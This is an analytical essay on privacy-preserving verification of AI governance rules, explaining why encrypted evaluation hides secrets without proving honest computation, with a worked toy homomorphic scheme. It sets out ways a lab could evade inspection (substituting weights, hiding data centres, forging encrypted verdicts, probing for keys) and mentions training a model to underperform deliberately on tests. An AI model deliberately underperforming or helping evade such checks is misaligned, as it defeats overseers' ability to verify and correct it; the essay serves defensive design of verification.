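# Confidentiality and Verifiability in Privacy-Preserving AI Governance Proposals

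## What an inspector needs to know and what the inspected party wants to hide

Privacy-preserving verification in AI governance means checking whether a company or state follows a rule about its AI systems without revealing the systems' inner details. The rule might cap the computing power used to train a model, require certain safety tests before release, or restrict military uses. A government can impose it on companies, or rival governments can agree to it by treaty. The evidence needed to check compliance tends to be information the inspected party badly wants to keep secret. Many proposals therefore use cryptography, especially techniques that compute on data without exposing them. Some wrongly assume that keeping a computation secret also ensures that it was carried out as claimed.

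Researchers call the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Their prover may be a company or a government, and their verifier a government body or a third party. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that two states under the same treaty may each have to play both roles at once, trying to show their own compliance while checking the other's.

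### One rule, one model, two sets of secrets

Suppose a rule forbids deploying any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon. The test has 100 questions worth one point each. A laboratory has built a model that would score 70 if tested fairly on every question, so the rule forbids its release. The laboratory is the prover, and the verifier is an inspectorate that knows the questions but not that the model would score 70. Baker and colleagues mention a rule of this form, and warn that someone must still determine separately whether limiting a test score reduces the underlying danger.

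The inspectorate could answer its question easily if the laboratory handed over a copy of the model. Such a model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, a paper on outside testing of AI systems, put the cost of training an advanced commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars; Harack and colleagues put the cost for the largest models in the hundreds of millions. Governments also worry about stolen weights for reasons of national security. Access is harder to arrange for a test of dangerous skills, because the inspectorate will want the version of the model that has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Laboratories have extra reason to protect that version.

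The inspectorate also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a laboratory that saw the 100 questions in advance could train the model to fail on them while leaving its skills otherwise intact. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure devices that would work alongside AI chips, gives this danger as a particular reason for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected the American emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the pollution controls whenever it detected no test. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is under way and runs the system itself.

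Leaks also happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Accidental leakage tends to raise a score, while the laboratory in the example would want to lower it, but in both cases the score no longer measures the skill. Some questions are also dangerous to publish because of what they contain.

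Outside testers have commonly worked by sending questions to a service that the developer runs. The weights stay with the developer, but the developer's servers receive the questions in readable form. Some developers promise not to keep the questions, but testers cannot check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one.

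Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R<sub>M</sub> what the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. The second overlap arises because a laboratory, though it doesn't need the test questions themselves, does need assurance that the inspectorate is staying within agreed bounds. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which would reveal the questions.

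Trask and colleagues report what they believe is the first test of a company's frontier-class model on another organisation's closed benchmark in which both stayed secret. Google contributed the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that used the old public model GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions, so neither party risked exposing a secret.

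### Transparency against security

The conflict is sharper between states, and Harack and colleagues call it the transparency-security tradeoff. A verifier needs information to judge compliance, but a state restricts information to protect itself, since an inspector who comes to count warheads, for example, also sees the base where they are kept.

A party's willingness to accept inspection depends heavily on how sensitive the information is. According to the account that Harack and colleagues follow, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him. Willingness also depends on how much an inspection reveals beyond what the inspector needs to know. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that effective inspectors would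 have had to gather information about civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. If intelligence agencies have already found out everything an inspection would reveal, the inspection gives away no further secrets.

In AI governance, inspectors would find it very useful to confirm that every declared chip is where its owner says it is, but an army that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* finds the tradeoff between verifiability and confidentiality most acute in such cases, where a basic fact like location or computing capacity could reveal something else of strategic value.

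Engineers can do little about how sensitive a secret is, but they can reduce how much an inspection reveals beyond what the inspector needs. Harack and colleagues observe that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff between confidentiality and verifiability. They call the ideal "verifiable confidential computing", in which nobody else can tell what the prover computed, but the prover can later show exactly and completely what it did. They know of no system that achieves this, though they think existing hardware could approximate it.

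That ideal requires both secrecy and proof, but a technique can provide secrecy without proof. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), a framework for controlling who learns what from shared data, illustrates the difference with a letter. The envelope stops strangers from reading it, the signature verifies what went in, and the wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it on the way.

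### Five guarantees

W stands for the weights used in the test, Q for the questions, and f for the program the two parties have agreed on, which asks the model each question, marks the answers, and adds up the points. With the true weights and the true questions, f(W, Q) = 70.

*Confidentiality* means that nobody learns the protected data beyond what the agreed output reveals. If the inspectorate receives only a yes or a no to "above 50?", it learns at most one bit about the model. If it receives the score, it learns one of 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits about a file of billions of numbers. A verifier who could repeat the test at will with questions of its own choosing would learn much more, so *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* treats protecting inputs and preventing reverse engineering from outputs as separate problems. Confidentiality does not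 require the output to be true, so a machine that ignored W and Q and always printed "30" would still keep both perfectly secret.

*Integrity of computation* means that the output is what the agreed program produces from the given inputs. Trask and colleagues call this veracity, and say it fails when a computing provider pretends to run the customer's program, runs something else and sends back false results. The laboratory could report 45 when the program produced 70. It could also stop after 60 questions, when a model that gets 70 per cent right will have about 42 points, and report 42 as the total.

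*Input authenticity* means that the inputs are the real ones, so that W is the weights of the model the laboratory deploys. Suppose the laboratory also keeps an older model that scores 30. If it feeds in the older weights, the program runs correctly and outputs 30, which is the older model's score and not the deployed model's. Bucknall and colleagues see a standing temptation to make such a substitution, because the most commercially useful version of a model may not be the one that does best in an audit. The Gemini pilot does not obviously close this gap. Trask and colleagues describe checks on the software that handled the weights, but none that tied those weights to the model Google's customers use. The laboratory has a similar worry about Q, since a file of supposed test questions could serve some other purpose.

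*Completeness* means that the check left out no relevant model, chip or computation. Suppose the laboratory declares, deploys and submits the older model, which passes with 30, while the model that scores 70 serves customers from a data centre unknown to the inspectorate. The tested weights are real and the computation is correct, but the check has missed a model in use. Baker and colleagues split the problem into undeclared work on declared machines and machines that nobody declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how the operator of a computing cluster could show that no undeclared work ran there. Completeness is hard to show because it means proving an absence, a problem that has little to do with computers. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence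 of different kinds to show credibly that it lacks one.

*Verifiability* means that a party that did not run a computation can check whether a claim about it is true. It can apply to any of the other four properties. If the laboratory runs the test honestly and reports 70, integrity holds, but an inspectorate with only the laboratory's word cannot confirm this. Similarly, a developer's promise not to store test questions may well be true, but the promise alone does not let others verify that the questions stay confidential.

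The distinctions matter because a cheat needs only one gap. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational prover will attack whichever part of a scheme is least likely to catch it, so the scheme's overall detection rate is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose the inspectorate has a 99% chance of noticing a falsified computation, a 60% chance of noticing a swapped model and a 20% chance of noticing a hidden data centre. A laboratory that wants to cheat would hide a data centre, and raising the 99% to 99.9% would not make it more likely to be caught.

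Even all five together do not make a test good. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list the main difficulties in evaluating another country's model: testing the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having an evaluation that works. If the laboratory guessed what kind of questions to expect and trained its model to underperform deliberately on them, f(W, Q) may really be 40, even with genuine weights, an honest run and nothing left out.

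### What each tool takes in and gives out

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read. The inspectorate could send the laboratory encrypted questions and decrypt the answers, without the laboratory reading either. The method is slow. *SoK* (Oualha, 2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, finds that engineers mostly use it for running models, since training them takes far more computation.

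Secure multiparty computation (MPC) computes a result from several parties' private inputs and gives it to them. The laboratory would enter its weights and the inspectorate its questions, and both would learn whether the score exceeds 50. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), a paper on outside testing of general-purpose AI, groups MPC and homomorphic encryption under "input privacy".

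A commitment is a short string computed from a piece of data that ties its publisher to that data without revealing it. The laboratory could publish a commitment to its weights. If it later produced weights for inspection, the inspector could use the string to check whether they were the weights it had committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, a laboratory could prove that the model behind a published commitment scores at most 50 on a certain test. The laboratory would ordinarily need to see the test to build the proof, and Bucknall and colleagues note that two auditing schemes of this kind assume that the model's owner sees the whole audit.

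Attestation produces a fingerprint of the software a chip has loaded, signed with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then tell which program is running. In the GPT-2 trial, the protected machine that held both the model and the biology questions certified that it had run only the evaluation code that Anthropic and the institute had both approved.

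## How hidden computation comes to be mistaken for honest computation

Suppose the inspectorate and the laboratory settle on homomorphic encryption, and the answers that the inspectorate decrypts earn a score of 30. The laboratory never saw a question and the inspectorate never saw a weight, so it is tempting to conclude that the laboratory has kept the rule. That conclusion needs five premises:

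1. The secrets stayed hidden.
2. The agreed program ran.
3. It ran on the real model and the real questions.
4. Nobody left out a relevant model, chip or computation.
5. The true verdict reached the inspectorate.

The first four premises correspond to confidentiality, integrity of computation, input authenticity and completeness. The fifth concerns the final step of reading out the result. If premises 2 to 5 hold and the verdict is a pass, the laboratory has kept the rule, even if somebody stole the questions the next day. Premise 1 made both parties willing to take part, but it has no bearing on whether the 30 is true.

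Homomorphic encryption by itself secures only premise 1. Modern schemes let anyone encrypt under the inspectorate's public key, so the laboratory could make up 100 answers, most of them wrong, encrypt them and send them back without running a model. The encryption would still work correctly, as it would if the laboratory ran the older model or hid a data centre.

Premise 5 depends on who holds the key. If the parties swapped roles, so that the laboratory encrypted its weights and the inspectorate ran the test on its own machines, the inspectorate would know which program ran. But the score would be encrypted under the laboratory's key, so the laboratory could decrypt a 70 and report 45. The swap would fix the problem with premise 2 but create one with premise 5, and the laboratory would still choose which weights to encrypt.

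With MPC, both sides can learn the verdict directly, but the basic protocols assume that each side follows the steps. In their survey of cryptographic tools for AI, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write that MPC also produces no proof of integrity that an outsider could check later. A treaty body that took no part in the protocol would have to trust the participants' report of the result.

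Secrecy gives the inspectorate little evidence that a computation was honest. Suppose the inspectorate puts the chance that the laboratory is breaking the rule at 20%, and assumes that a rule-breaker would always fake a pass. A pass is then certain whether or not the laboratory is honest, so seeing one should leave the estimate at 20%. If a separate check caught 99% of faked passes, the chance after a clean result would be 0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8), or about 0.25%.

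### The slip in print

Ben Harack, first author of the Oxford report on verification, also wrote a shorter article for the legal and policy site Lawfare. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) summarizes "privacy-preserving" techniques as ones in which one party runs code on its private data and shows the result to another party, B, who "can be certain that the correct code was run against the correct data". Read alone, the passage goes straight from premise 1 to premises 2 and 3. Harack adds, correctly, that all parties can inspect such code down to the byte, but reading a program does not establish that it is the one that ran.

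The rest of Harack's article supplies most of what the nutshell passage assumes. He describes confidential computing, in which the chip isolates a computation from the machine's operator and provides attestation, but he doubts that the present technology would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, he proposes hardware that produces cryptographic commitments as the prover computes, and a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, that later checks the prover's data against those commitments. He does not hold that encryption alone proves honesty, but a reader who stopped at the nutshell passage could easily think he does.

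The article covers premise 4 less fully. Harack suggests a state could show that it is not building a superintelligence, which would require evidence about machines both inside and outside the scheme. In the longer report, Harack and colleagues ask for more, and one scheme there combines a jointly verified data centre with purpose-built verification hardware installed in other data centres.

The mistake is more explicit in *Why Your AI Is Only As Good As Your Data Integrity* (2026), a page on the website of Enveil, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. The page reproduces part of a Forbes article that credits homomorphic encryption with "creating mathematically provable integrity guarantees". That claim is the article's own, and Enveil's chief executive contributes only the phrase "holy grail". The excerpt also warns that an adversary who alters targeting coordinates can do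 more damage than one who steals them, but homomorphic encryption alone does not solve that integrity problem.

Specialists contradict the claim. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) states that a typical homomorphic scheme "by itself cannot ensure that the correct operations have been done". The consortium is an industry body that promotes a rival technology, so it has an interest in saying this. But Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), who are trying to improve homomorphic encryption, make the same point in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. They explain that people can compute on the encrypted data only because it is malleable, meaning it can be altered without the key, and that this also lets the computing party depart from the requested computation.

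A personal blog post, *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), makes the same mistake in AI safety. Its author, a self-described beginner in fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), proposes that a model's owner encrypt the model's answers so that only the owner and the evaluator together can decrypt them. A program would compute the accuracy from the encrypted answers, and the two would jointly decrypt the total. The author concedes that the scheme is impractical but offers it as an illustration of what FHE can do "where there is absolutely no trust". Nothing in the scheme proves that the encrypted answers came from the owner's model. The author has a regulator vouch for the test data, and later remarks that owners cannot be left to run deeper analyses of their own models because they might impair the results, but owners could also tamper with the answers they submit.

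Nobody has measured how common this mistake is, and a few texts can't show that. The closest thing to evidence comes from Viand and colleagues, who write that work on FHE has "mostly overlooked" integrity and that virtually all schemes and applications assume a server that follows instructions. This is evidence of what researchers have left out rather than what they believe, since a cryptographer who writes down such an assumption presumably knows it is there.

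Some authors in AI governance distinguish confidentiality from verifiability. In a talk on protecting AI hardware, *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) describes encrypted computation as a way to protect users' data and model weights, then treats verifying the computation as a separate question and answers it with zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a secure environment that the verifier relies on to report accurately and the prover relies on to reveal nothing else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board credits confidential computing, not encryption in general, with letting two parties run code they can both review without either revealing its inputs.

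### What "secure" and "correct" promise

The word "secure" causes part of the confusion. Computer scientists traditionally divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the UN board describes an AI system's security as "confidentiality or integrity". Someone who hears that a computation is secure may therefore think of either confidentiality or integrity.

"Integrity" also has more than one meaning. Allen and colleagues distinguish computational integrity, which is whether the program ran as claimed, from data integrity, which is whether the program fetched its data from the named source. The Confidential Computing Consortium instead distinguishes data integrity from code integrity. Its comparison of technologies lists homomorphic encryption as providing data integrity "subject to code integrity", but not code integrity itself. On that reading, the data is safe from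 improper change as long as the right program is running, which is what the inspectorate wants to know.

"Correct" misleads in a more technical way. A homomorphic scheme has a procedure Enc that encrypts, a procedure Eval that computes on encrypted data, and a procedure Dec that decrypts. For a program f and an input x, cryptographers call the scheme correct if

Pr[Dec(c) = f(x)] = 1, where c = Eval(f, Enc(x)).

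Viand and colleagues describe correctness as meaning that "any honest computation will decrypt to the expected result". A pocket calculator is correct in this sense if it gives the right sum whenever someone presses the right keys. The definition covers only ciphertexts that Eval produced, so it does not apply to a laboratory that never ran Eval.

The property the inspectorate needs is soundness, and it requires a further procedure, Verify, which accepts or rejects what comes back:

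Pr[Verify accepts c and Dec(c) ≠ f(x)] ≈ 0, whatever c a cheat with realistic computing power can construct.

An ordinary homomorphic scheme has no Verify algorithm, so the inspectorate has no procedure for rejecting an answer. Viand and colleagues add one and define "completeness" to mean that Verify always accepts an honest result. The term has nothing to do with whether every model has been declared.

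Even with Verify, a result can be "correct" without establishing premise 3. When the computing party supplies a private input w, such as secret weights, soundness guarantees only that *some* w exists for which Dec(c) = f(x, w). The older model's weights are such a w, so the laboratory could run the agreed program on them and pass the check with a genuine proof of a score of 30.

Readers also tend to remember a security theorem's conclusion and forget its condition. The standard guarantee for homomorphic encryption is roughly "if the server follows the protocol, it learns nothing about the data". The condition contains premise 2, so anyone who cites the theorem in support of premise 2 mistakes an assumption for a result. Viand and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable where trusted institutions cooperate on their own data. An inspectorate cannot make it about a laboratory, because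 the inspection is meant to find out whether the laboratory deviates from the protocol.

Confidentiality often depends on integrity, rather than the reverse. Viand and colleagues describe attacks in which a server returns malformed results and uses the client's reactions to work out the secret key. Allen and colleagues give a simpler case, which they compare to whispering a secret to a gossipy confidante. A patient sends a medical question over a private channel to what looks like a trustworthy model, and the program at the other end forwards it to an insurer.

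Enclaves probably contribute most to the confusion because they offer both confidentiality and integrity. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected part of a processor that shuts out the rest of the machine. Confidential computing relies on enclaves, though its name mentions only confidentiality. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that enclaves keep data secret and assure users that the computations are "actually the correct computations", and that approaches without such hardware often lack this assurance. Its *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) also credits protected virtual machines with both guarantees.

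Enclaves also add much less overhead than MPC. Allen and colleagues report that confidential computing adds less than 7% to the cost of running a language model with eight billion parameters. A leading MPC system took about five minutes to produce each token, a word or piece of a word, with a model of similar size. Demonstrations on all but the smallest models therefore tend to use enclaves, as the GPT-2 trial did, and people can easily credit privacy techniques in general with what the enclave's attestation achieved. People can also expect too much of enclaves themselves. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes a hypothetical security official who treats them "like a panacea for all trust problems".

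People also mistake honest computation for hidden computation. Blockchain engineers use short proofs to show that they have processed a batch of transactions properly, and they call such systems "zk" for "zero-knowledge", a term that refers to secrecy. The transactions are usually public, so the proofs hide nothing, and Allen and colleagues call the label largely a misnomer.

### A framework that separates them

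In 2020, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* had already set out a vocabulary that avoids this mistake. It concedes that protecting inputs and outputs "may appear sufficient", but argues that recipients also need grounds to trust what they receive, so privacy "exists in tension with verification". The framework includes input privacy, output privacy, input verification (where information came from), output verification (how someone processed it), and flow governance (who may change the arrangement).

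*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins et al., 2023) applies the terms "input verification" and "output verification" to AI. Input verification could show researchers which version of a model they evaluated, and output verification could show that the owner ran exactly the evaluation code they requested. The paper also names an "edit problem", in which whoever stores information can change it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a laboratory could decrypt a result of 70 and report 45.

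The framework's terms fit the five premises fairly well, with one gap.

| Premise | Nearest component | Tools listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secrets stayed hidden | Input and output privacy | Homomorphic encryption, MPC, enclaves and others; for outputs, mainly differential privacy, which adds noise to results |
| 2. Agreed program ran | Output verification | None by name |
| 3. Real model and questions | Input verification | Signatures, zero-knowledge proofs, input privacy techniques "with active security" |
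| 4. Nothing left out | None | None |
| 5. True verdict arrived | Output verification, in part | None by name |

Flow governance matches none of the premises, though it affects whether all of them stay true if someone later tries to change the program.

The lists of tools separate privacy from verification less clearly than the definitions do. Enclaves appear under input privacy with homomorphic encryption and MPC, with no note that they can also attest to the program. Under input verification, the words "with active security" are crucial because they restrict the entry to protocols that withstand a party who deviates, but a newcomer could easily miss them. Under output verification, both papers say that technical tools combined with input privacy techniques could let an auditor learn a test's result and be sure that the test ran properly, but neither names the tools. A reader trying to identify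 them will find homomorphic encryption and MPC a page earlier. Zero-knowledge proofs would be a better choice, but they are listed under input verification.

Under flow governance, both papers recommend MPC as a way to share control over data, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* contrasts its "hard cryptographic limitations" with threats of legal retribution. Those limits fail if enough of the parties pool what they hold, which the passage on tools doesn't mention. A later example in the same paper does take this into account, since the parties sharing control over household energy meter data include consumer groups, which the paper describes as unlikely to collude against the customer.

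According to the paper, input and output verification are probably unnecessary in the energy example because no party has an incentive to corrupt the data or the computation, but competing research groups may need output verification to show that the data's owner really ran the requested analysis. A laboratory whose model would fail a test, or a state whose rival is checking its compliance, has far more reason to cheat than the parties in either example.

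The framework comes closest to addressing premise 4 in an example about voting, in which an election authority publishes the result with cryptographic evidence that lets each voter confirm that the tally includes their vote. That works because every voter knows that their own ballot exists and can look for it. If the laboratory hides a data centre, only the laboratory knows what is missing.

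## Homomorphic encryption and the server that computes something else

A laboratory can pass an encrypted test without running a model because homomorphic encryption must allow ciphertexts (encrypted data) to be altered. Whole numbers are enough to show why. In 2010 van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published a homomorphic scheme that works on integers, and *Revisiting Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2023) gives a single-key version in two short formulas.

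### A scheme small enough to work by hand

The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is either 0 or 1, the key holder picks a small random number r and a large random number q and computes

c = m + 2r + pq.

To decrypt, the key holder divides c by p, keeps the remainder, and checks whether it is odd or even:

m = (c mod p) mod 2.

The division removes pq and leaves m + 2r, which cryptographers call the noise. Since 2r is even, the noise is odd when m is 1 and even when m is 0.

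Let p be 1001, and let 1 mean "violation" and 0 mean "compliant". Encrypting a 1 with r = 3 and q = 5 gives 1 + 6 + 5005 = 5012. Dividing 5012 by 1001 leaves a remainder of 7, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1. Encrypting a 0 with r = 2 and q = 7 gives 0 + 4 + 7007 = 7011. Dividing that by 1001 leaves a remainder of 4, which is even, so it decrypts to 0.

Someone without the key can now compute on the two hidden bits. The sum of the ciphertexts is 12,023, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the key and decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 + 0. Their product is 35,139,132, which leaves 28 and decrypts to 0, correct for 1 × 0. On single bits, addition is "exclusive or" and multiplication is "and". Engineers can build any program from those two operations.

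The noise grows with each operation. Adding the ciphertexts, whose noise was 7 and 4, gave a noise of 11, and multiplying them gave 28. Once the noise passes 1001, the remainder no longer equals it. Multiplying six copies of 5012 should give an encryption of 1, but the noise is then 7^6 = 117,649, which leaves a remainder of 532 and decrypts to 0.

Now suppose 5012 is the encrypted verdict on the laboratory's model. The laboratory adds 1 and sends 5013, which leaves a remainder of 8 and decrypts to 0. This changes the verdict from "violation" to "compliant", and the laboratory does not need to know p to do it. Adding 1 flips whichever bit is encrypted, so a laboratory that could not guess the verdict might turn a pass into a violation. Doubling the ciphertext avoids that risk. Twice 5012 is 10,024, which leaves a remainder of 14. Doubling makes the remainder even, so the result decrypts to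 "compliant" whatever the original verdict was.

Practical schemes are much more elaborate than this toy. The noise provides security. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 5005 and 7007, and Euclid's algorithm would immediately find their greatest common divisor, 1001. With noise, an attacker has to find an approximate common divisor, and *Approximate common divisors via lattices* (2011) lists the difficulty of that problem among the assumptions behind the integer scheme. The problem is only difficult when the numbers are enormous, since a computer could find a four-digit p by trying every odd number.

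A practical scheme also has a public key, which lets people encrypt without being able to decrypt. *Attack on Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (Gu, 2012) describes the integer scheme's public key as a list of numbers, each a multiple of p plus a small even number. To encrypt, a sender adds together some numbers from the list, another small even number, and the message bit. Suppose the inspectorate publishes 2004 (2 × 1001 + 2) and 3007 (3 × 1001 + 4). A sender who wants to encrypt 0 can add them together with an extra 2 and get 5013. The laboratory got the same number by tampering with 5012, so even the holder of the secret key cannot tell from 5013 whether it came from an honest sender or a cheat.

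Finally, a practical scheme needs a way to control the noise. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme with Symmetric Keys* (2013), the integer scheme at first supports only a limited number of operations. Its designers then simplified decryption until the scheme could run its own decryption on encrypted data, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same message with less noise. This step, called bootstrapping, accounts for much of the computation in encrypted AI. Modern schemes also replace single integers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, so one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers. Most recent work on encrypted language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which computes on approximate real numbers. These changes improve security, capacity and speed, but anyone can still add something to a ciphertext.

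### What correctness and secrecy leave open

The two standard guarantees of a homomorphic scheme do not rule out such tampering. Correctness covers only honest runs, so it requires that 12,023 decrypt to 1 but places no condition on 5013.

Security against chosen-plaintext attacks concerns what an eavesdropper can learn. Cryptographers define it through a game in which an attacker who has the public key, and can therefore encrypt anything, picks two messages. A referee secretly encrypts one and gives the attacker the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance.

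This game does not include evaluating a function, returning a result or decrypting anything. If the laboratory discards the encrypted questions and sends back a fresh encryption of 0, it still learns nothing about them, so the scheme is as secure as before, even though the laboratory made up the verdict.

The laboratory could turn 5012 into 5013 without the key because the scheme is malleable. Designers of ordinary encryption can rule out malleability by meeting a stricter definition of security, in which the attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one whose contents it has to guess. Viand and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption inherently cannot meet this definition. In the toy scheme, an attacker who has to guess the contents of 5012 could add 7011, which it knows to be an encryption of 0, and ask for the decryption of 12,023. The answer, 1, would also be the plaintext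 of 5012.

### Who holds the key and who computes

The inspectorate encrypts its 100 questions and keeps the key. The laboratory runs the encrypted questions through its model on its own machines, with the weights unencrypted. The laboratory cannot misreport the score because it cannot read it, but it can still fake the answers, use a weaker model or hide another model.

This arrangement protects the questions better than the weights. Running a model multiplies the encrypted questions by the weights, which can leave traces of the weights in the noise. Suppose the inspectorate sends 5012 and the laboratory multiplies it by a weight of 3 to get 15,036. The decrypted bit is 1, which shows only that the weight is odd. But the inspectorate has the key, so it can also see the remainder, 21. It knows it used noise of 7, so the weight must be 3. To prevent this, the laboratory can add an encryption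 of 0 with much larger random noise. Noise of 300 would turn 21 into 321, which is still odd but no longer reveals the weight.

Cryptographers call this remedy noise flooding. Viand and colleagues think that without it, the noise usually reveals little about the server's program beyond what the result already shows, but a laboratory may want stronger protection, which existing systems do not always offer. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an openly available language model on encrypted prompts and treated its weights as public, whereas in an inspection the weights are the laboratory's most valuable secret.

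In one arrangement, the laboratory holds the key. It encrypts its weights and sends them to the inspectorate, which runs the test on its own machines with its own questions. The inspectorate then knows which program ran, but the laboratory still chooses which weights to send, and it can misreport the score unless it also proves that it decrypted the result honestly.

The laboratory is also at risk, because the inspectorate is now the server and might compute something other than the score. It could return an encrypted piece of the weights and claim that it was the score, and the laboratory would decrypt it and hand it over. The laboratory can limit the damage by releasing only whole numbers from 0 to 100, or only a yes or a no. Small leaks would still add up over many requests, so it must also limit how many it answers.

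A third party, such as a cloud company, could run the test on encrypted weights and encrypted questions. Both must be encrypted under a common key for the company to combine them. If the inspectorate alone held the decryption key, it could read the weights as soon as it obtained the ciphertexts, so the laboratory and the inspectorate can split the key and decrypt only together. The company learns neither the weights nor the questions. But it can run any program, or use the public key to encrypt a made-up score of 30, and both parties would decrypt and agree on the same false score. The laboratory could also supply the wrong weights, or refuse to help with the decryption if it expected to fail.

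### How false results can expose the questions

Without integrity protection, the inspectorate can also lose its secrets if the laboratory sees how it reacts to altered ciphertexts. In the toy scheme every whole number is a valid ciphertext, so the laboratory can send plain even numbers as if they were encrypted verdicts. An even number below 1001 is its own remainder and decrypts to "compliant", while one between 1001 and 2002 leaves an odd remainder and decrypts to "violation".

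The laboratory sends 2, 4, 8 and so on, and watches whether the inspectorate raises an alarm. The first alarm comes at 1024, so p lies between 512 and 1024. The laboratory then keeps halving the interval. After 18 reactions in all, it knows that 1000 raises no alarm and 1002 does, so p is 1001, and it can read every question it has received under that key. A key with 1,000 binary digits would take about 2,000 reactions.

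Attacks on practical schemes use the same idea. In one that Viand and colleagues describe, against an older scheme, the server returns a special ciphertext that makes decryption output the secret key. A client would easily notice this. In a subtler attack, the server increases the noise so that the result decrypts correctly under some secret keys and to garbage under others. If the client then asks for the computation again or breaks off contact, the server learns something about which kind of key the client has. Researchers have developed practical attacks of this sort against all the major schemes.

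A proof that the server ran the agreed program does not always stop it from computing something else. Suppose the program multiplies the client's data by one private set of weights and adds another, as neural networks do at every layer. If the server makes the first set all zeros, it can choose the output through the second set and still truthfully prove that it ran the program. Viand and colleagues therefore also require the server to prove that its private inputs lie within a safe range.

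Other researchers assume that the server never sees how the client reacts to a result. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) rules out key recovery because the client decrypts only the final output and returns nothing. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) requires that the server learn neither the decrypted result nor whether the client's check succeeded. It suggests sending dummy requests at regular intervals to hide the client's behaviour.

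That condition is hard for an inspectorate to meet, because its job is to react. If it forbids a release, the laboratory learns that the verdict was "violation". Returning the score or discussing individual answers would reveal more. A new key for every inspection would be better protection, since the laboratory in the toy example would then see one reaction per key instead of 18.

### Adding a check

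Verifiable homomorphic encryption adds the Verify procedure that ordinary schemes lack. Researchers have built it from authentication codes, from proofs and from enclaves.

An authentication code is a secret tag that lets its owner detect changes to data. Ordinary codes stop matching once someone computes on the data, so checking a computation under homomorphic encryption requires codes that still match afterward. *vFHE* (Lou, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) uses a secret checksum. Suppose the questions are the numbers 3 and 4, and the model is a single weight of 10, so the right answers are 30 and 40. The inspectorate picks secret multipliers, 5 and 7, and computes 5 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 43. It encrypts 3, 4 and 43, and the laboratory multiplies each encrypted number by 10. The inspectorate decrypts the results, 30, 40 and 430, and checks that 5 × 30 + 7 × 40 equals 430.

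If the laboratory changes the 30 to 31, the sum becomes 435 and the check fails. The laboratory cannot adjust the 430 to match, because it doesn't know the multipliers. The check also adds little server time. On an encrypted matrix multiplication, Lou and colleagues measured 2,124 milliseconds with the checksum and 2,078 without it.

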